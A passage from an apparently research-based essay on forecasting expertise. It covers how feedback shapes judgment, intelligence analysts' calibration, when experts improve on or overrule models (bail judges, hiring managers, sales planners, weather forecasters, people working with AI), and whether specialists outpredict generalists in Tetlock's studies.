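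Participants still did worse than someone who ignored the descriptions and answered "no" every time. Fifty cases are enough to learn that violent arrests are rare, but they give less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a cue that correlates 0.2 with the outcome. Lin and colleagues could not easily test whether feedback also helped participants rank defendants by risk, because participants changed how they used the probability scale as they learned. The researchers suspect that ranking would be harder to improve.

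People who got no feedback ranked defendants poorly when they had more information to weigh. In one set of cases, some of them read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drinking. The half of the defendants they rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by an existing risk checklist included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own formula included 80%.

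The participants were members of the public who were paid a dollar plus a bonus of up to five dollars, so judges might do better or learn faster. Participants also received tidy, relevant facts, which judges don't get in a courtroom. *Scientific American* reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the results. But because Lin and colleagues assigned feedback at random, their experiment is much better evidence about the effects of feedback than any comparison between doctors and weather forecasters.

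### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if people learn accurate lessons from experience in it, and *wicked* if feedback is missing, late, ambiguous or distorted. Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest environments to video games, in which players try something, see at once whether it worked, and start again without penalty. In a wicked environment, more experience can make a person more confident in a false belief.

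People often see only some of the outcomes they need to judge their forecasts. If a manager interviews 100 applicants and hires the 20 who impress most, and 16 of them do well, the manager will probably conclude that the interviews work. But if 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, the success rate is 80% in both groups and the interviews added nothing. The manager won't find this out, because the rejected applicants work elsewhere. Similarly, a parole board learns of its mistake when a released prisoner commits a crime, but not when it refuses to release someone who wouldn't have committed one.

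Shopkeepers face a milder version of this problem. If they have coats left over at the end of winter, they know exactly how many people wanted one, but if they sell out, they know only that demand was higher than their stock. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which this lopsided feedback led people to underestimate average demand, even though they had been taught basic stock management and were paid to be accurate.

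A forecaster can also cause the outcome he predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a physician in early twentieth-century New York who had a feeling for which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. His feedback was fast and clear but entirely misleading, because he checked patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. Acting on a forecast can hide mistakes as well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, point out that a physician whose patient recovers is unlikely to question the original forecast, even though the treatment may have caused the recovery.

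Some outcomes are hard to interpret. An emergency doctor sees how a patient responds in the first few hours but rarely learns what happened months later, and by then other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behaviour have affected the result. Doctors also see more of the patients who return, and those patients are not a representative sample of everyone they treated.

Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from feedback, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe that they expected it. Writing down a probability in advance prevents this, but it doesn't prevent excuses. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) lists two common ones, that the event almost happened and that it will still happen if everyone waits a little longer. Such excuses are sometimes valid. If someone gives a 30% chance of a fatal clash between China and Japan by a certain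 date and no clash occurs, that single outcome is very weak evidence that 30% was too high.

Organisations can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Tetlock and Mellers argue that when politicians berate an intelligence agency for missing an attack, its easiest response is to issue more warnings. The agency then misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and is no better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. A year later it may face criticism for the false alarms.

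### Intelligence analysts: accurate without being scored

Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts forecast well, although Shanteau had listed them among the experts who do badly. Their study checked 1,514 forecasts that analysts of the Middle East and Africa had written for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. If good forecasting depends on good feedback, these analysts should have done badly. Intelligence analysts answer questions about unusual events, their agencies seldom score their forecasts, and the outcomes can be unclear.

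The analysts recorded a probability for each forecast, such as one in ten for "very unlikely", and two experts from outside their division judged what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for giving the base rate every time. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, while the best forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts explained about 20%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since their probabilities were not extreme enough. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.91.

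Mandel and Barnes think accountability helped the analysts forecast accurately without systematic feedback. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers in government, whereas experts in academic studies know that researchers will analyse their forecasts anonymously. Managers also reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented, so each forecast was partly a group product. Groups tend to predict better than their individual members, as Goldberg found when he averaged his clinicians' ratings, so this review could explain some of the analysts' accuracy even if they learned nothing from outcomes.

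Tetlock and Mellers suspect that the questions were easy. Of the forecasts, 59% were for less than six months ahead and 96% for less than a year, while many in Tetlock's earlier study were for five years ahead or more. Over half of the analysts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means they were certain or almost certain, and right. Experts rated the difficulty of each question only after the outcome was known, when hindsight can make any outcome look obvious. In a forecasting tournament with similar time frames, Tetlock and Mellers's best teams had scores similar to the Canadian analysts'.

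*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", again found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts did as well on the key judgments highlighted in their reports as they did in general, which counts against the idea that trivial questions inflated their scores. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the first study had ambiguous outcomes, but leaving them out doesn't explain the good result, because the Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial credit. Comparing the analysts with a no-change forecast would be a better test, because predictions such as "neither country will start a war in the next six months" are usually right regardless of who makes them.

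The analysts had some feedback, though they didn't get regular reports of their scores. They followed their regions for a living and would have noticed whether a president fell or a war began. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that Barnes, who ran the division, had assigned fixed numbers to the words analysts used for probability and was already tracking how events turned out.

That may explain the analysts' underconfidence. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones, a skill they could have learned from study and from following the news. But they didn't know how good they were at it, which is hard to find out without a record of how past forecasts turned out. Mandel and Barnes tried replacing each probability with a more extreme one, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. This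 correction was fitted to the same forecasts it was tested on, and it turned every 90% into a certainty, so analysts shouldn't apply it automatically. Still, the result suggests that a record of their accuracy would have helped the analysts correct most of their miscalibration.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this Canadian research and notes that most intelligence organisations still don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

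### Can training and scoring replace natural feedback?

Scoring can quickly fix overconfidence. In a 1980 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, and after each session a researcher spent five to ten minutes going over their calibration with them. Nearly all the improvement seems to have come from the first conversation. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* reports a similar gain for people whose predicted ranges for future values were too narrow at first.

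Stone and Opel (2000) showed in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that discrimination needs a different kind of help. They gave people slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then spent a few minutes looking at a graph of their own calibration and getting advice on it. Another heard a half-hour lecture on art history and practised on 20 slides. A third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged a hundred new slides. The table gives the results for the harder half, before and after training.

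| | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown their calibration | 19 → 11 | 56% → 58% | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Taught art history | 18 → 18 | 57% → 71% | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| Neither | 19 → 17 | 58% → 60% | 0.29 → 0.27 |

People who saw their calibration said 0% and 100% less often, but they knew no more about art. People who heard the lecture learned to tell the periods apart but stayed just as overconfident. On the easier slides, they became overconfident by 11 points instead of 4, even though they were right more often. A specialist's training may likewise add real knowledge but increase confidence even more.

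Benson and Önkal found much the same with football games in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback about their calibration improved it. According to Stone and Opel, the participants who got feedback about their discrimination did not improve on any measure. Telling people that they can't separate winners from losers doesn't show them how to do it.

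Teaching can supply cues that people would take far too long to discover on their own. Larrick and Feiler stress that medical students start with what thousands of earlier studies found, so they don't have to discover treatments by trial and error. They then practise on real patients while a senior doctor corrects them immediately. Flight simulators let pilots practise emergencies that most will never face. In both cases, someone else has already worked out which cues matter, so learners need feedback only on how well they use them.

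When outcomes are slow to arrive, forecasters can also practice on old cases whose outcomes are already known. It had taken a year or more to learn whether each defendant in Lin and colleagues' experiment would reoffend, but participants who got feedback saw 50 outcomes in one sitting. Lin and colleagues suggest that judges record their risk estimates and get regular reports on what happened to the people they released. These reports could correct a habit of predicting too many crimes, but they would not cover the people judges kept in jail. A judge who wrongly feared a certain type of defendant, and never released one, might therefore never discover the mistake from the reports.

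## When does an expert improve on a model's forecast?

In 1954 Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula for predicting how people spend their free time. The formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but then the sociologist learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would abandon the formula's forecast. Psychologists now call any fact that justifies overruling a formula a *broken leg*.

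Grove and Meehl explain why it is so safe to override a formula's forecast that someone will go out if that person has a broken leg. Nobody could be mistaken about the cast, and everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go out. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

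A fact has to be very informative to reverse a confident forecast. An 84% chance that Professor X will go to the cinema means odds of 5.25 to 1. To make staying at home the more likely outcome, a new fact must be more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A hip cast easily exceeds that ratio. Suppose that Professor X only looks tired, and that tiredness is twice as common among people who stay in. The odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a 72% chance of going, so the observer should lower the forecast a little but not reverse it.

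### Why experts see too many broken legs

Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to argue that clinicians must usually be wrong when they override a formula. When the two make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and in studies they rarely are. The argument is weaker for the many studies that found the two about equally accurate, because the overrides in those studies must have been right about half the time.

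Clinicians may not notice this because they remember the formula's mistakes that they caught, or could have caught, and forget the correct predictions they would have overridden. They can also forget to compare a special case with ordinary ones. Dawes and colleagues describe a test of this at the University of Oregon, where a formula screened out weak applicants for graduate study in psychology. Dawes secretly passed some of the screened-out applicants to the admissions committee because they seemed to have a special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant had a comparable strength and better scores.

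Knowing a subject well can make people more tempted to override a useful rule. In a 1986 experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people picked which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

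Grove and Meehl acknowledged that clinicians often disagree with a formula because they weight the same facts badly or inconsistently, not because they have a special fact in mind, such as a broken leg. Some good overrides could go unnoticed among these errors. If so, telling clinicians never to act on special facts would prevent the good overrides without making their weighting more consistent. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians follow the formula except in very clear cases, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

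### Bail judges

Courts have since provided some of the best evidence. US judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial based partly on a prediction of what they would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning model. In simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But the study compared the model with judges working alone, so it didn't show what happens when judges see a model's advice and can overrule it.

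Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied when judges improve on an algorithm's forecasts, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

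A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one, regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers traced how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below a given risk score had gone free.

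Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

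The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. More skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar amounts of experience. Police work was the only background characteristic that clearly predicted skill, and former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group.

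To find out what skilled judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues built models that copied judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the models that copied them, and the other judges did worse than theirs. In the lens model's terms, the skilled judges had a positive C, or valid knowledge that the formula missed. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail money. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

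Less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) finds that after these judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. Skilled judges showed no such drop. A vivid case can seem like a good reason to override the model's forecast even when it concerns a different defendant.

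The findings about why some judges did better than the algorithm are less certain than the finding that most did worse. The estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers counted judges as skilled unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm. Some of the "skilled" judges may have done worse too. Judges may also have had goals besides preventing misconduct, although the main result held when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted offences by their cost to society.

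Public pressure did not seem to improve judges' use of the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed its advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before their own re-election votes. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

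Employers have a similar problem when a manager likes an applicant who did badly on a test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced.

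The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. They divided the total by the maximum possible for that group of applicants, so that managers with few green applicants would not look unusually stubborn. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. Short stays mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, so managers did not appear to be trading longer stays for faster workers.

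Exceptions also seem to have reduced the test's benefit. Introducing the test lengthened jobs by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The study's main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. These results make it unlikely that managers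 usually had good private reasons for their exceptions, though some may have.

### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Important facts that a model lacks are clearer to company planners than to judges or recruiters. For example, a planner may know that a shop is going to halve the price of a product next month, when the forecasting software doesn't have that information. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their software's forecasts, and a food manufacturer adjusted 91%.

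At the three companies that weren't retailers, planners' adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make a large adjustment only when they have reliable information, because a large mistake would embarrass them. Planners seemed to make many of the small adjustments to show that they were doing their job.

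Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If planners had made only their downward adjustments, they would have reduced the error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. An override can look like poor judgment when the planner and the model are estimating different quantities.

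The companies may also have made their software's forecasts easy to improve on. Some planners gave the software only the last six months of sales, too little to learn a seasonal pattern. Part of what the planners added may have been information they had not given the software.

Later evidence is less favourable to planners than the 2007 averages. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, and the results varied between datasets.

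*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, where merchants could change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. Their changes raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the forecasts unchanged. The experiment also showed that more accurate forecasts need not bring higher profits. Running out of a profitable part may cost far more than stocking one too many, and an accuracy score that treats both errors alike would not reflect this difference.

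### Weather forecasters and better models

Weather forecasters are known for their good calibration and have worked with computer models for decades. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) measured how much forecasters at a US government centre improved on these models. For heavy rain (at least an inch in 24 hours) on the first day of the forecast, the forecasters improved on two American models by 20% to 40% over about two decades, and on the stronger European model by 5% to 15%.

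The forecasters also improved on statistically corrected forecasts of maximum temperature several days ahead. Like the sales planners, they generally improved accuracy a lot when they made large changes, in this case of 8°F or more. But the best automated systems, which combined many model runs and corrected their known errors, were about as accurate as the forecasters or more accurate.

Machine-learning models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics for each forecast, have since raised the standard again. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) tested Google DeepMind's GraphCast against the leading physics-based model. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, altitudes and times up to ten days ahead. The European weather centre began running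 its own machine-learning model operationally in February 2025, and the US weather service introduced several that December.

Experts may now add less to models' hurricane forecasts than they used to. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center write the official forecasts after looking at many models. According to preliminary figures that Ars Technica reported in November 2025, a Google DeepMind model predicted the tracks of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecasts did. One season has few storms, so the result could partly be luck.

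Machine-learning models have been weaker on weather outside the range of their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the leading physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than the machine-learning models, which tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. A forecaster who knows this has a good reason to override their forecasts when a record looks likely. Even then, the better forecast may come from a different model rather than from the forecaster's own judgment.

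### People working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people improved on an AI's accuracy depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and an AI identified 73%, but together they identified 90%. In another, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and an AI was 73% accurate, while people using the AI were 69% accurate. People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it will often reject good advice.

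Today's AI systems are much stronger than those in the experiments, so the average is weak evidence of how people would do with current ones. If the pattern still holds, human changes will make the answer worse on more tasks as AI gets stronger. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 doctors, reports a similar result with a newer system. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But these were written cases, so the doctors could not notice anything about the patient that GPT-4 had not been told.

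Forecasters can also average an expert's forecast with the model's instead of letting the expert overrule it. In a 1990 business study cited by Dawes and colleagues, Blattberg and Hoch recommended giving equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's. The managers had inside information that the models lacked. Averaging uses some of that information and limits the damage when the manager is wrong. It would work badly if the expert knew of a broken leg, because the average would still give Professor X about a 42% chance of going to the cinema.

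### When to overrule the model

Successful overrides most often involve information the model lacks, but a later model may be able to use it. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted their survival better than APACHE-II, a scoring system that had only part of what the examinations showed. In 1991 the developers of its successor, APACHE-III, reported that the new system beat such judgments, though doctors still came out ahead of scoring systems when researchers pooled twelve studies in 2006. The bail judges' advantage may be temporary too. They usually decided before the hearing from a written report, so a new algorithm could use much of the information the skilled judges relied on.

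An expert who knows about a rare factor keeps an advantage over a model for longer, because the model cannot learn much from few examples. But rarity also makes the expert's own belief harder to check. A broken leg is safe to act on because its effect is obvious. A parole board may think that a prisoner's unusual family situation will keep him out of trouble, but that effect is not obvious, even if the situation is as rare as a broken leg.

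When the environment changes, an expert may be justified in overruling a model across many cases at once. Dawes and colleagues note that statisticians can re-estimate a formula as new outcomes arrive, so a change doesn't have to make the formula useless. But until enough outcomes have been collected, someone who understands the change may forecast better than the formula. The danger is that experts will see a change that hasn't happened. Planners at one company that Fildes and Goodwin studied threw away sales data more than three years old because "the trends were different" then, and there was no evidence that they had checked this.

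Experts can learn whether their overrides help only if they record the model's forecast, their own forecast, the reason for the change and the outcome. Even then, it can take a long time. If someone's overrides of yes-or-no predictions are right 60% of the time, it takes about 190 overrides to be reasonably sure that they are beating a coin toss. The average bail judge in Angelova and colleagues' study made about 110 overrides in three and a half years. In more than half of those, the judge jailed a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, and so never learned whether the algorithm had been right.

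Sales planners could collect 190 outcomes in a month or two. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments. But none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed recorded them effectively, so their planners could not tell which kinds of reason had led to better forecasts.

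## Do specialists outpredict informed generalists?

Many political questions can't be answered with a formula, so a government that wants to know whether a neighbouring state will break up has to ask people. It could ask someone who has studied that state for twenty years, or a well-informed person who works on something else. The best-known evidence on whether the specialist's greater knowledge improves forecasts is Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, which people often cite for findings it does not contain.

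### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the subjects ranged from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. Collins reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They might predict whether a government would lose, hold or gain ground at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Most questions were about outcomes one to five years ahead, and experts answered some in their own specialty and some outside it.

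| Compared with | How the experts did |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on every answer | Slightly better |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Extrapolating the recent past | Worse |
| Statistical models fitted to past data | Much worse |

Tetlock's "dilettantes" were experts forecasting outside their own area, although the word suggests amateurs. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, checked the book for their review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and found that the dilettantes also had doctorates. So the study suggests that a China specialist can predict Soviet politics about as well as a Soviet specialist, but not that anyone who follows the news can.

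Kahneman and Klein's mention of a newspaper reader seems to come from a remark made at a lunch in Berkeley in the late 1980s. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that his lunch companion, apparently Kahneman, guessed that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. The undergraduates were the closest group to ordinary readers in Tetlock's book, and the experts beat them easily.

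In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite his book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit. The experts he studied beat chance but did worse than simple extrapolation. The second result is harder to explain away, though Collins partly excuses it on the grounds that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads instead of building a model.

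Thinking style separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones, but years of experience and working in the right field did not. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything *hedgehogs*, and experts who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas *foxes*. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes revised their forecasts by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should have cut a forecast from 80% to 50%, a fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a hedgehog to about 74%.

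Thinking style matters less for a panel than for a single adviser. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', presumably because hedgehogs with opposite big ideas make opposite mistakes. Open-mindedness can also backfire. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and had them divide the question into detailed scenarios and give each one a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% for foxes. Even after the foxes scaled their answers back to 100%, they forecast no better than hedgehogs.

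### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked a few dozen people about much slower changes. They estimated the chance that each listed country would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

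The 1997 forecasters counted as experts on a topic if they had written articles or other analysis about it. Of the 34, 11 qualified on nuclear proliferation and 9 on borders. Under a looser definition, 4 of the 13 forecasters from 1988 also counted as proliferation experts. The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent roughly a minute on each country.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast has the benefit of hindsight.

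| | Cases that changed | Base-rate forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

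Specialists clearly predicted proliferation better than generalists but did no better on borders. Both groups were well calibrated on proliferation, so the specialists' advantage lay in distinguishing countries that were more likely to proliferate from those that were less likely. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) lists the 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists gave lower chances than generalists to Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Both groups put Iran at around 50%. When specialists rated proliferation as more likely than not, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

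The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference between the topics to what he calls causal regularity. A country that wants a bomb needs certain technology and a strong motive, so specialists can learn what to look for. Borders change for far more varied reasons. Treisman also expects expertise to help most when regularity is moderate, which resembles the proposal that experts gain most on moderately structured problems.

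A simpler possible reason the border specialists had no advantage is that the questions covered disputes from Quebec to Kosovo to the Chinese–Indian frontier, and hardly anyone is an expert on all of them. On most questions, border specialists, like Tetlock's dilettantes, had good general training but no special knowledge of the place.

Another political scientist, Etel Solingen, suggests that the generalists relied too much on a standard theory that states with dangerous neighbours will eventually want their own nuclear weapons. That would explain why they gave higher probabilities than specialists did for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The theory leaves out domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military strikes. In 1963 President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries might have nuclear weapons, but by 2023 only nine did.

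If the specialists' advantage came from knowing which cues matter, they could pass it on. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might capture most of it:

- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its survival is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

Two yeses followed by two noes mean a high risk. One proposal is to give generalists a checklist like this in a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049.

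The proliferation result is encouraging for specialists but fragile. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and two of those cases were linked, since Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 just after India did. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent, although some countries appear six times. The explanation based on causal regularity also came after the scores, so it can be criticized as circular, as can Kahneman and Klein's appeal to low validity.

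The specialists may also have been lucky, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (higher is worse).

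### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The Good Judgment Project won the US intelligence tournament and was the first to identify superforecasters. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported, based on a leak, that its best forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. People still cite the figure as proof that talented amateurs outpredict experts.

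The document usually cited for it is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Ignatius can't have taken his number from that paper, because it covers forecasts made between August 2013 and May 2014. It also makes a different comparison, between the analysts' internal prediction market, where the price served as the group's forecast, and an algorithm that combined probabilities stated by the project's volunteers. The algorithm used each person's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and strong test scores, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. On 139 questions, the algorithm's error was about 35% lower than the market's.

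That final push, called *extremizing*, can greatly improve a score. Each person in a crowd has only part of the evidence, so the crowd's average forecast tends to be too close to 50%. Suppose the average is 70% for events that actually happen 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13. An algorithm that raises every 70% to 90% scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is 31% lower, without any new information from the crowd.

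The analysts' forecasts did not get this treatment. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin estimated the like-for-like gap at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Goldstein and colleagues' algorithm combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the study did not test superforecasters on their own. Leech and Yagudin at first described the result as a win for superforecasters, as some of the project's researchers had. They corrected this after a commenter objected and Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the paper had no superforecaster-only pool.

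The analysts may not have been specialists on the questions either. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on intelligence forecasting, points out in a comment on the review that the analysts chose what to forecast. An analyst who covers the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble for fun. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether superforecasters or specialists forecast better.

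Analysts sometimes know things that outsiders don't. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put it above 50% until mid-February. This is one memorable case, so it can't show how often classified information helps.

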